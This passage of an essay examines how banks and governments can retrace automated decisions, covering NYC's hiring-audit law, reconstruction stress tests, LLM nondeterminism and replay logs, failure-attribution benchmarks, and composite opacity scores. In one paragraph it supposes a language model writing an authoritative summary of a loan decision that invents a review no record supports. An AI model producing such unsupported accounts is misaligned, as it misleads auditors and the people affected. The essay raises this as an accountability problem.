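### New York's hiring-audit law

Governments can require companies to publish documents, and New York City has done so for software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* explains that Local Law 144 lets an employer use such a tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published information about the audit and notified candidates. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

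For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%). Employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their software, so an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer uses no covered tool, has decided that the law does not apply, or has ignored the law.

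The city had trouble telling these cases apart too. A December 2025 audit by the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations where the city had found one. According to the comptroller's press release, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the city struggled most when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. An authority that relies on published documents may therefore miss the companies that don't publish any.

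Even full compliance would not let a rejected candidate retrace how the decision about her was made. The audits report an impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's selection rate. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. This ratio can expose a pattern that no single rejection would reveal, but it contains no information about any one woman's application. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, job seekers also can't be expected to find or use the documents.

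The city also counts documents when it reports on itself. A later state audit examined the city's oversight of AI, including its reliance on agencies to report their own tools. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) quotes a spokesperson's reply that the latest annual report covered a "record number of algorithmic tools". The reply does not show whether agencies had left any tools out.

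### How extra documents hide things

Too many documents can be as much of an obstacle as too few. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a bank can bury the relevant page among many others, on purpose or by accident. They draw on Cynthia Stohl, Michael Stohl and Paul Leonardi, who call this the transparency paradox.

Excess documents make it especially hard to tell that information is missing. If the approver's name is somewhere in 6,000 pages, the woman's lawyer may find it on the first day, but to be sure it is missing she has to search every page, which takes 60 hours at 100 pages an hour. Additional documents can also create new doubts. It is harder to establish which lending policy applied from three undated versions than from a single dated one.

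This can happen without the bank intending it. Suppose its internal auditors check each year that every model has a risk assessment, a fairness report and a signed approval form. Staff will learn to produce documents that pass, and the easiest way is to copy last year's and change the date. If the auditors later ask for more detail, the documents will get longer. This process gives no one a reason to check whether the approval form identifies the right model version.

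Software that writes the documents can make this worse or better, depending on where it gets its information. Liang and colleagues found that about 85% of the few environmental sections in their study matched the standard text of two programs for building models. They welcomed this because the programs track a model's carbon emissions automatically. A program that copies the model version and the time of a decision straight from the system can likewise be more reliable than an officer who types them from memory.

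A language model can also write a convincing document without a record behind it. *The Reconstructability Gap* (2026) argues that AI systems produce authoritative accounts that influence decisions but leave no lasting record that anyone could attribute or reconstruct. Suppose the bank asks a language model, 14 months after the refusal, to summarise how the bank reached its decision. The model may write that "an authorised officer reviewed the application in full", because such summaries normally read that way. But if no trace of the officer's name or review survives, no analysis can recover them, so the model must have guessed.

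The length of a document also used to be some evidence of effort. The detailed model cards in Liang and colleagues' experiment averaged about 600 words and each took a person 40 minutes to write. A language model can now write one in seconds. The bank could reduce this problem by labelling generated text, dating it and linking each factual statement to the log entry or stored file that supports it. An auditor could then check a sample of the links and ignore any statement without one.

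### What documentation makes possible

Records of the right kind are still worth keeping. A log can show that the bank's risk limit was 0.7 on the day of the refusal, but not why the bank chose 0.7 or who agreed to it. Only documents record those facts, and a short memo written at the time is much better evidence than a manager's recollection.

A well-designed record can also let an auditor answer questions about a decision. *Brain API* (Chernov, 2026) proposes that systems store a "decision artifact" for each choice an agent makes. It contains the goal, the versions of the rules that applied, the options the system considered and the reasons it rejected some of them. In Chernov's comparison, this artifact was enough to answer all six audit questions, while an ordinary control log, which records whether one proposed action passed the rules, was enough to answer two.

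Chernov could also re-derive every decision from its record alone, which makes a false rationale easier to catch. If the bank's record gives "score above the risk limit" as the reason for a refusal, an auditor can apply the stored limit to the stored score and check whether that leads to a refusal. But Chernov tested only the application of explicit rules, and his system could express only 28 of the 49 policies in one library. The system would not explain why a language model selected one payslip over another.

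Nian and colleagues suggest a much shorter document, which they call an Auditability Card. A developer answers six questions: which actions the system records, which phases it covers, which rules an auditor can check, how far back responsibility goes, what protects the record, and what happens if logs are missing. For Aegis, the last answer is that it has no built-in way to recover missing logs. A bank that read this before buying would know to keep its own copies of the logs.

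## Testing retraceability by reconstructing past decisions

A bank cannot tell whether its logs are good enough until somebody tries to retrace a decision with them. In the paper that AEPROSER submitted, García-Maceiras proposes that institutions try this before a dispute forces them to. In his "reconstructibility stress test", an institution picks an old decision, such as a refused loan, and tries to retrace it from archived data, model versions and governance documents. The testers time the work, judge whether the account is coherent as evidence, and note whether the reconstruction depended on particular employees or outside companies.

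He does not say how to pick the decisions, who should retrace them or what counts as a pass. A bank could settle those points as follows:

1. List all the decisions from the period, using a source other than the agent's log, such as the register of letters sent. Otherwise, nobody can draw a decision that the log missed.
2. Draw some cases at random. Separately, pick some risky ones, such as disputed refusals, decisions from the week of a model update, and cases where an officer overruled the score.
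3. Define success, partial success and failure before anyone opens a file.
4. Give each case to people who had no part in the original decision.
5. Allow only archived records. Testers may ask where an archive is, but not what happened.
6. Record the time taken, every missing item, and every item that only one employee or vendor could supply.
7. Compare the finished account with something the bank does not control, such as the applicant's own copy of the letter.

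*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an invented example that shows why the last step matters. A trading agent's books show 3,000 shares, while the broker's statement shows 2,800. The agent's records might be complete and consistent, but a reviewer who read only those would accept the wrong number.

For loan refusals, the definitions might look like this:

| Result | What the testers achieve |
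|---|---|
| Success | They recover the inputs, model version, lending rule, agent's steps and responsible officer within five working days, and nothing conflicts. |
| Partial success | They recover all of this, but it takes longer or they need help from one particular person. |
| Failure | They cannot recover one of these items, or the records conflict. |

If the testers found the woman's payslip, score and lending rule but the approval came from a shared account, her case would count as a failure. Unless the bank defined failure in advance, it might be tempted to call the missing name a minor gap. The exercise can also expose problems that record fidelity and similar measures miss, such as an archive that contains every field but nobody can open any more.

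### How many decisions to test

Suppose the testers retrace 59 random decisions without a failure. If 5% of all the bank's decisions were impossible to retrace, each case would have a 95% chance of success, and the chance of 59 successes in a row would be:

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%

A run without failures would be even less likely at a higher failure rate, so the bank can say with 95% confidence that its rate is below 5%. With 58 cases, the chance of seeing no failures at a 5% rate would be 5.1%, slightly above the 5% allowed. As a rule of thumb, n cases without a failure put the upper limit at about 3/n, so the bank would need about 300 such cases to support a claim that its rate is below 1%.

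Three failures in 60 cases are 5% of the sample, but the true rate could be much higher. The upper limit is the rate p at which three or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

Σ C(60, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, 3

Here C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 60 cases fail. The solution is about 12.4%. At that rate, the chances of zero, one, two and three failures are about 0.04%, 0.3%, 1.3% and 3.4%, which add up to roughly 5%. A bank that reported "95% of decisions retraced" would describe its sample correctly, but up to one in eight of all its decisions might be untraceable.

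How partial successes are counted can matter just as much. If the 60 cases include six partial successes as well as the three failures, counting the partial successes as failures raises the upper limit from 12.4% to 24.7%.

A small test also rejects many good banks. The table shows how many random cases a bank needs to support a claim that its failure rate is below 5%, depending on how many failures the test allows. The last column gives the chance that a bank with a true failure rate of 2% passes.

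| Failures allowed | Cases needed | Chance that the 2% bank passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |

The bank has to choose the number of cases and allowed failures before the test starts. If it keeps adding cases after a failure until the figures look acceptable, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

These calculations apply only to the random cases. The risky cases are included because a random sample may contain very few of them. If 4% of refusals date from the week of a model update, 60 random cases will include only two or three of them on average. The bank should report the two sets of results separately, since failures among deliberately chosen cases are weak evidence of the overall failure rate.

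### The Dutch audits

Outside auditors have examined government algorithms, though mostly without retracing individual decisions. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and policy, published *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* in 2022. The court tested each algorithm against a framework it had developed the year before, covering governance, data and model quality, privacy, ethics and IT controls. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

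The court chose algorithms that had a substantial effect on citizens or businesses, so the six failures out of nine can't be used to estimate the failure rate across the whole government. In a wider survey in 2024, it counted 433 AI systems at 70 government organisations. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only about 5% of the systems were in the public algorithm register. An auditor sampling Dutch government decisions at random would therefore have needed a more complete list of systems than the register.

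These audits can show that an agency lacks the controls it needs to retrace decisions, but having those controls doesn't prove that it could retrace a particular refusal. The bank therefore also needs to test individual cases.

### Why a language model may not repeat its answer

If the bank kept the scoring model's file and the inputs, it can run the model again and expect the same score. Rerunning the agent is much harder. The company that hosts it may have retired the version that handled the application 14 months ago. Ren and colleagues point out that vendors also update hosted models, so the version a firm checked may not be the one running. The bank may also have rewritten the agent's instructions. And if the agent looks up a lending policy or a bank balance during the rerun, it may get the current one.

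Even with all of this unchanged, the text may vary. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so the output should be the same every time. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported giving an Alibaba model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as his birthplace and eight with "New York City".

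The cause is rounding combined with shared computers. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 disappears in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. The agent's answer about one applicant could therefore depend on how many other people were using the server at that moment.

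Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant operations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. The fix slowed generation. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one.

Others soon reduced the slowdown. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported a slowdown of about 34%, compared with 61.5% for the original method. But when one customer needs repeatable answers, everyone sharing the server may get slower service. In a test described in *LLM-42* (2026), the server's total output fell by 56% when just one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer. This may explain why companies at that time mostly used repeatable modes for debugging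 and verification.

The repeatable modes also sometimes failed. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the repeatable modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, in two configurations each. They varied the batch and other things that should not affect the result, such as whether the server processed a long prompt in one piece or several. Three of the four configurations always produced identical numbers with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches with Google's Gemma 3 4B under every kind of variation. Such mismatches can change the text, though they don't always.

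Qin and colleagues then built a program, Vosti, and used proof-checking software to verify that these variations cannot change its results. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode, but more slowly than either program's normal mode. The guarantee holds for a fixed model and set-up, including hardware, so the bank would also need to preserve or describe these.

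The company running the agent would also have to use a repeatable mode from the start. If it turns that mode on 14 months later, new runs will match one another but may all differ from the original run.

### Playing back a recording

The bank can avoid most of these difficulties by recording the agent's run instead of repeating it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that stores every response from the model and its tools, along with a digital fingerprint of the request that led to it. During playback, the system looks up each stored response without calling the model. A strict mode stops with an error if part of the program relies on something outside the log, such as the current time.

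*Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out four conditions for this to work:

- The task, starting state, code and settings are the same as before.
- Apart from the model and outside services, the system always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The recording includes every response, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the run.
- Before returning a stored response, the system checks that the current request matches the original one.

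Reconstructing a decision does not require the model to produce the same output again. For the disputed loan, a recording could show exactly which payslip the agent opened and how its output led to the draft letter, even if the model no longer existed.

But playback cannot show whether the agent would choose the same payslip again, because the model's choice is part of the recording. *Proof of Execution* (2026) also notes that a successful replay establishes only that the record is internally consistent, not that the outside world is unchanged. If the agent received a wrong bank balance, the playback will return the same wrong balance.

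### What a repeated answer proves

A live rerun can test whether the agent would make the same decision again, but matching decisions may hide large differences in how it reached them. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 invented financial cases. For each case, he calculated the share of runs that gave the most common decision and the share that had the most common complete sequence of tool calls, including their inputs and results.

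| Model | Agreement on decisions | Agreement on complete sequences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 45.0% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate in all three runs. But in the first run, it searched for earlier fixes with a slightly different term and found none, while in the other two it found an entry describing 50 similar cases. The loan agent could likewise recommend refusal every time while relying on different documents, and an auditor who compared only the recommendations would not notice.

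Perfect agreement doesn't show that the records are complete, either. In another experiment, Khatchadourian took the records of 48 runs and deleted the first tool call from each, then every tool call. The altered records still agreed with one another perfectly, because each had lost the same information. A check for required tools caught the deletions in only half the runs, because the other half required no tools. Comparing the records with a separate log, written as each tool finished, caught every deletion.

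The number of reruns also affects the result. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a system that returns one answer 90% of the time and another 10%. Three runs will all agree 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³), but eight runs will all agree only about 43% of the time. A bank that requires unanimous reruns therefore has to specify how many, or its vendor could pass by running the agent fewer times.

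*The Irrecoverable Institution* (2026) argues that replayability, rather than explainability, should be the standard for banks that use AI agents. Replayability is easier to test, but a bank might reproduce the woman's refusal word for word and still not know why the agent recommended it.

To investigate the cause, the bank has to change something and run the agent again. It could process her file 20 times with the payslip from her unpaid leave and 20 times with an ordinary one. If the agent recommends refusal 18 times with the first payslip and 3 times with the second, that is strong evidence that the payslip affects how the agent treats such a file. It is weaker evidence about the original run, because the agent's output can vary between runs, and weaker still if the model has changed since.

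Ren and colleagues suggest that auditors could account for this variation by sampling decisions, replaying them, and reporting how often the replays matched and why others diverged. An auditor should be able to reproduce the decision or explain the divergence from the records alone, without relying on the agent's own account. A different answer would not automatically be a failure under this standard. If the records show that the company has since replaced the model, the auditor can test whether that explains the difference. Without a recorded model version, she cannot distinguish a changed model from ordinary variation.

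Few research systems would pass a reconstruction test. Ren and colleagues looked for five elements in studies of AI trading agents: time-stamped inputs, the agent's reasoning, the link between an order and its purpose, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most complete study recorded three of the five. The systems studied are mostly research prototypes, so banks' own systems may keep better records.

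### Finding the step that went wrong

Even a complete record may not reveal where a mistake began, because several agents may have worked on an application and one agent's error may only become visible in another's output. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a benchmark that measures how well language models can find the source of a failure. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems of cooperating agents. The correct answer for each log is the earliest step at which fixing a mistake would have made the task succeed, along with the agent that made the mistake.

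The best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. People found the task hard too. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first labels. They settled these by discussion, so some of the labels treated as correct answers are debatable.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could find and classify 841 labelled errors in 148 detailed logs. The best model at the time, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, did both correctly only 11% of the time.

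Newer models alone have not solved the problem. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that newer models did no better on TRAIL when they had to judge a whole log at once. Dividing the logs into short sections and judging each separately worked best. In October 2026, *ReCast* tested three recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, by showing them a log one step at a time. The models identified the right step in about 11–32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of logs. The comparison did not include GPT-6 Astra, which may do better. Specialised methods have raised the scores on Who&When, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) finds that every method it compared is still markedly worse at identifying the step than at identifying the agent.

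Simple guesses are a useful comparison. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always choosing the middle step would find the labelled error 3% of the time in *TRAIL*'s software tasks and 10% of the time in its research tasks. GPT-4o, an older model, came within two steps of the error in 18% of the logs but never found the exact step.

The right answer also depends on what counts as a cause. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where the agent first went wrong from the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. These can be different steps. Suppose the agent misreads the date on a payslip, and a later check that should have caught the error does not run. The misreading came first, but running the check would also have prevented the wrong refusal.

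The choice can shift the blame from one company to another. *CoLFA* (2026) describes the labelling rules of LongRCA, another benchmark. These rules attribute the decisive error to the instruction if the instruction already contains it, and to the recipient if the recipient departs from a sound instruction. In the loan case, if the bank had told the agent to use the most recent payslip, whatever it showed, the error would lie in the bank's instruction. If the bank had told the agent to skip months of unpaid leave, the error would lie with the agent.

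Every log in Who&When comes from a task that visibly failed. A refused loan is harder to analyze because the bank may not know whether the refusal was a mistake. A model's guess about the faulty step can help a reviewer decide where to look first, but she should confirm it by correcting that step and rerunning the case. Ren and colleagues also propose planting known errors in test systems and measuring whether reviewers find the source and every decision it affected, without flagging unaffected decisions. A bank could do this with copies of old files before it relies on any such tool in a dispute.

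### How often to repeat the test

A good test result goes out of date because, as García-Maceiras warns in the AEPROSER paper, retraining changes models, record-keeping gets worse under pressure of work, and reorganisations break up chains of responsibility. Since these changes can happen gradually, he recommends regular reassessment, though he gives no interval, and further reviews after significant model updates or major changes in outsourcing. A failed test would lower his rating of the institution's capacity to retrace decisions.

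The bank could spread the test over the year. Checking five random cases a month takes as much work as checking 60 once a year, but the bank would discover problems sooner. If a software update made 20% of new refusals untraceable, five cases drawn from that month's refusals would have a 67% chance of including at least one untraceable refusal. After two months, the chance would be 89%. But the yearly total would be an average over 12 months in which the system may have changed several times.

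The sample should also include old decisions, because a refusal from 14 months ago may be harder to retrace than one from last month. The bank could give new testers ten cases that others retraced successfully the year before. If the new testers fail, something has been lost since, such as a password, a vendor's archive or an employee who knew where the files were. The time retracing takes can give an earlier warning. If cases that used to take two days now take six, or if every search depends on the same person, the bank has a problem even if the testers still succeed.

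Some tests should take place before a change. When a vendor announces that it will switch off a model version, the bank can retrace a sample of the decisions that used it while that version is still running, and copy anything missing from its own records. It can do the same before a contract ends or a long-serving employee leaves.

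## One score or a structured profile

By now the bank could have a dozen measurements of its loan system, including a g-mean² for the agent's chain of thought, a record fidelity for the log and a failure rate from the reconstruction test. To decide whether the system is too opaque to use, the bank can merge these into a single number, called a scalar score, or keep them side by side as a structured profile. This choice can determine which system passes.

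The standard guide to combining measurements into one score is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It is about ranking countries on things like technology and competitiveness, but the same arithmetic applies to loan systems.

### Which numbers can be averaged

On an ordinal scale, the numbers give only an order. For example, on the integrity strength scale that Nian and colleagues use for logs, level 3 is better than level 2 and level 2 is better than level 1, but the two steps may not be equal improvements. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, equal differences represent equal amounts, so averages make sense.

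When ordinal levels are averaged, the ranking can depend on how the levels are numbered. Suppose the bank needs two logs, one for the agent and one for the officers' approvals. Vendor P protects them at levels 3 and 0, and vendor Q protects both at level 2. Q looks better, with an average of 2 against P's 1.5. But Nian and colleagues could have numbered the four levels 0, 1, 2 and 10 without changing their order, and P would then average 5 while Q still averaged 2. Setting a minimum level for each log avoids this problem. If the bank requires both logs to link their entries by digital fingerprints, which is level 2 on the original scale, P fails under any numbering because its approvals log is at the lowest level.

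Makers of indexes often convert ordinal grades into scores anyway. Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* presents an index of how much the people affected by AI systems can influence them, and converts grades of 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 0.5 and 1. Solozobov's checks of agent logs also use 0, 0.5 and 1. These values count partial evidence as exactly half of full evidence, which may be a sensible convention but doesn't follow from the grades.

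### Three systems and three winners

Suppose three vendors each offer the bank a loan system, and the bank rates each system for model, process and responsibility opacity, from 0 (none) to 100 (complete). System A uses a neural network that nobody can follow, but keeps excellent records. System B is mediocre on all three. System C uses a simple scorecard and keeps poor records. The ratings are invented, and the example assumes they form an interval scale.

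| | A | B | C | Least opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model opacity | 90 | 45 | 20 | C |
| Process opacity | 15 | 45 | 80 | A |
| Responsibility opacity | 15 | 45 | 35 | A |
| Plain average | 40 | 45 | 45 | A |
| Weighted average (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) | 60 | 45 | 35 | C |
| Worst value | 90 | 45 | 80 | B |
| Geometric mean | 27.3 | 45 | 38.3 | A |

Using the same measurements, the bank would pass only A if it capped the plain average at 42, only C if it capped the weighted average at 42, and only B if it allowed no more than 50 on any dimension.

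The rules differ mainly in compensation, the extent to which strength in one area can offset weakness in another. In a plain average, one point less of model opacity makes up for one point more of process opacity. With weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, it makes up for three. The OECD points out that weights in an average are rates of exchange, although people usually think of them as measures of importance. A committee might agree that understanding the model is three times as important as keeping records, but hesitate to accept that a model 10 points easier to follow makes up for records 30 points worse, which the same weights imply.

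The geometric mean multiplies the values and takes a root, here the cube root. The OECD recommends it to index-makers who want to limit compensation, because high scores elsewhere then do less to offset a country's one very low score. That works when high numbers are good, but high opacity is bad, so the effect is reversed. A's two ratings of 15 pull its mean down from 40 to 27.3, and its incomprehensible model has little effect on the result.

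The bank could instead rate clarity, defined as 100 minus opacity. A would have clarity scores of 10, 85 and 85, with a geometric mean of 41.6, compared with 55 for B and 47.0 for C. B would be the clearest and A the least clear, which reverses the ranking by opacity. A bank that wants the geometric mean to penalise a single serious weakness therefore has to apply it to clarity.

Taking the worst value rules out compensation, but it also ignores the other dimensions, so a system rated 90 on all three would get the same score as A. The OECD also discusses an approach that keeps only the order of the results on each indicator and ignores the size of the differences. In a simple version, the bank would compare the systems in pairs and count the dimensions on which each is better. A beats both rivals on two dimensions out of three, so it wins again. A large lead on one dimension earns nothing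 extra under this rule, but better results on the other dimensions can still outweigh a very bad one.

### Choosing the weights

Weighting everything equally would not let the bank avoid the argument. The OECD points out that equal weights are still weights, and may disguise the lack of any basis for choosing them. If an index counts each indicator equally, subjects with more indicators get more weight. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, computing power has nine indicators and basic facts about the model have four.

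Overlapping measurements cause a similar problem. In the earlier example, the approver's name was missing from the bank's log, and that one gap lowered record fidelity, attribution completeness and policy decidability. An average of the three would penalise the bank three times. Index-makers often check for double counting by seeing which indicators rise and fall together, but the OECD warns against relying on this alone. In an index of business technology, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, yet they arguably measured different things.

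Another method is to have each expert distribute a fixed number of points among the indicators, which the OECD calls budget allocation. This works for up to about 10 or 12 indicators, beyond which the task becomes too taxing. The result depends on who takes part. The bank's model validators might choose weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, which favours C. Lawyers preparing for a dispute might choose 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and A would then do best by a wide margin, with 30 against 45 for B and 50 for C. A single set of weights can't suit both groups, because opacity depends on who is trying to understand the system.

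Sometimes the weights don't matter. One profile dominates another if it is no more opaque on any dimension and less opaque on at least one. Suppose a fourth system, D, has ratings of 95, 50 and 50. B dominates it, and the difference between their weighted averages is:

D − B = 50w₁ + 5w₂ + 5w₃

The weights add up to 1 and none is negative, so D always comes out worse. The bank can reject D without discussing weights.

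It can't rank A, B and C this way, because each is better than each of the others on at least one dimension. A weighted average can rank them, but any of the three can come first, depending on the weights. The lowest average wins. A wins with equal weights, C wins with weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and B wins with weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, which give averages of 48.75 for A, 45 for B and 48.5 for C.

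A small change in the weights can change the winner. If the model gets weight w and the other two dimensions share the rest equally, A's average is 15 + 75w and C's is 57.5 − 37.5w. A wins if w is below about 0.38, and C wins if it is above. Raising the model's weight from 0.35 to 0.40 would change the winner from A to C, and it is hard to imagine an argument precise enough to justify one figure over the other. The OECD recommends testing for this by varying the weights, the way scores are combined and the choice of indicators, and publishing how much the ranking changes.

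### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canada's federal departments have to score their automated decision systems. In the May 2026 version of its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, which oversees administration across the federal government, describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about how departments reduce it.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
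|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation** | **41** | **77** |

The calculation goes as follows:

1. The risk points add up to a raw impact score.
2. The mitigation points add up to a separate score.
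3. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The result is the current score.
4. The score as a percentage gives the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75%, and Level IV above that.

The level determines the department's obligations, such as what kind of peer review it needs and how much people must be involved in the decisions.

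Two questions are directly about opacity. As worded in *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), they require the department to say whether the algorithm will be a trade secret and whether its process will be "difficult to interpret or to explain". Both are yes-or-no, and the second doesn't specify who would find the process difficult.

These questions belong to the algorithm section, which can contribute only 15 of the 169 points, or about 9%. A system that earned all 15 and no other points would be at Level I, "little to no impact". That is reasonable for a tool that measures the impact of automation, since an incomprehensible program that sorts routine mail may do little harm. But it means nobody can infer a system's opacity from its level.

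The questions about retraceability count towards the mitigation score. They ask, for example, whether the audit trail identifies the version of the system behind each decision and the authorised decision-maker. A "no" adds nothing to the raw score and matters only if it brings the mitigation score below 62, the lowest whole number that reaches 80% of the 77 available points. A department can therefore miss 15 points and still get the full deduction. Mitigation questions are worth just under two points on average, so it could lose all the points on about eight typical questions, possibly including those two. It could also skip consultation entirely. A department with 40 mitigation points would still get no deduction if it started recording versions.

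One point can make a large difference near the cutoff. Suppose a system has a raw score of 98, which is 58% of the maximum and falls in Level III. With 62 mitigation points, its current score is 83.3, or 49%, which falls in Level II. With 61 points, there is no deduction. (The secretariat doesn't state outright that the level depends on the current score, but the deduction would otherwise have no purpose.)

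The secretariat also tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about mitigation, but it rewards ignorance on questions about risk. A department that doesn't know whether a vendor's algorithm is hard to explain gets the same points as one that has checked and found it easy. The score can therefore indicate the least opacity when the department knows least about the system.

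For example, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29 for a machine-learning tool used to manage the workload in Canada's employment insurance programme. The current score is also 30, so the department did not qualify for the deduction. The tool was at Level I, which required no peer review or public notice. On the 2026 scale, 30 points would be 18% of the maximum, which is still Level I. The 29 mitigation points would be 38% of their maximum, below the 80% needed for the deduction.

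Another employment insurance tool, which picks out claims where a recalculation is more likely to change the benefit, scored lower but received a higher level. Its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives a score of 27 and Level II. The departments probably used different versions of the questionnaire. For 27 points to exceed 25%, the maximum must have been below 108, while the other tool's 30 points would fit Level I only if the maximum was at least about 115. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has changed the questionnaire, since an earlier version had 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that the team in charge calls the assessment a work in progress. Improving it makes sense, but anyone comparing two scores has to check that they come from the same version.

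Readers can often see which answers contributed to a Canadian score. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* publishes assessments of systems for work permits, study permits and passports, among others. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* (2023), the immigration department's assessment of a work permit system, shows the points beside the answers. This follows the OECD's advice that people should be able to break a composite down into its parts. So an outsider can recover a profile from the document, even though the department's obligations depend on the total.

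### The case for one score

A single score is easy to compare and to publicise. The OECD quotes a description of two schools, "aggregators" and "non-aggregators". Aggregators believe that a summary number can capture something real and that emphasising it attracts the media, and with them policymakers. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues make a similar case in *The AI Power Disparity Index* for an index of who holds power over AI, citing the Human Development Index, which helped to broaden economic policy beyond income and growth. A newspaper can report that a bank came last of 20 for opacity, whereas few readers would study 20 profiles with a dozen measurements each.

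A score also provides a clear trigger for requirements. A Canadian department whose system reaches Level III knows which requirements apply, and a manager can't avoid peer review by arguing that the documentation is good. With a profile and no fixed rule, people can decide what matters after they have seen the results. The bank might reject A because nobody understands the model, then accept a similar system next year because its records are good.

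Non-aggregators reply that whoever chose the weights exercised the same discretion earlier, and may have done so with a favoured system in mind. Aggregators can answer that deciding early is still better, provided the bank publishes the weights and fixes them before it sees any results. I think that answers the concern about favouritism, but it doesn't make the chosen trade-off between models and records any more sensible.

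Bank regulators have had a similar debate about simplicity. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, argues that complex rules often work worse than simple ones when the future is uncertain. It compares two measures of a bank's ability to absorb losses. The leverage ratio divides the bank's capital by its total assets. The risk-weighted ratio first adjusts each asset for its estimated risk, which can require a large bank to estimate thousands or even millions of parameters.

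Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 of the world's largest banks, 37 of which failed or needed government intervention in the financial crisis. Before the crisis, the leverage ratios of those 37 averaged 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors'. The risk-weighted ratios of the two groups did not differ significantly. Among about 8,500 mostly small American banks, however, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure better than the leverage ratio. Haldane and Madouros suggest that elaborate rules may suit simpler banks, or that American banks, which already faced a leverage limit, had responded to it by buying riskier assets.

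Their evidence supports simple weights in particular. When they fitted a five-indicator model to samples of only 100 American banks, it predicted failures among other banks less accurately than any single indicator did. It even did worse than assuming the same risk for every bank. An institution that tried to work out the ideal weights for opacity from a few dozen disputes would probably have the same problem.

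The speech is weaker support for merging everything into one score. The risk-weighted ratio is itself a single number that depends on many judgements. A supporter of profiles could also cite the speech, because Haldane and Madouros wanted regulators to put the two ratios on a more equal footing and experienced supervisors to use more judgement.

### The case for a profile

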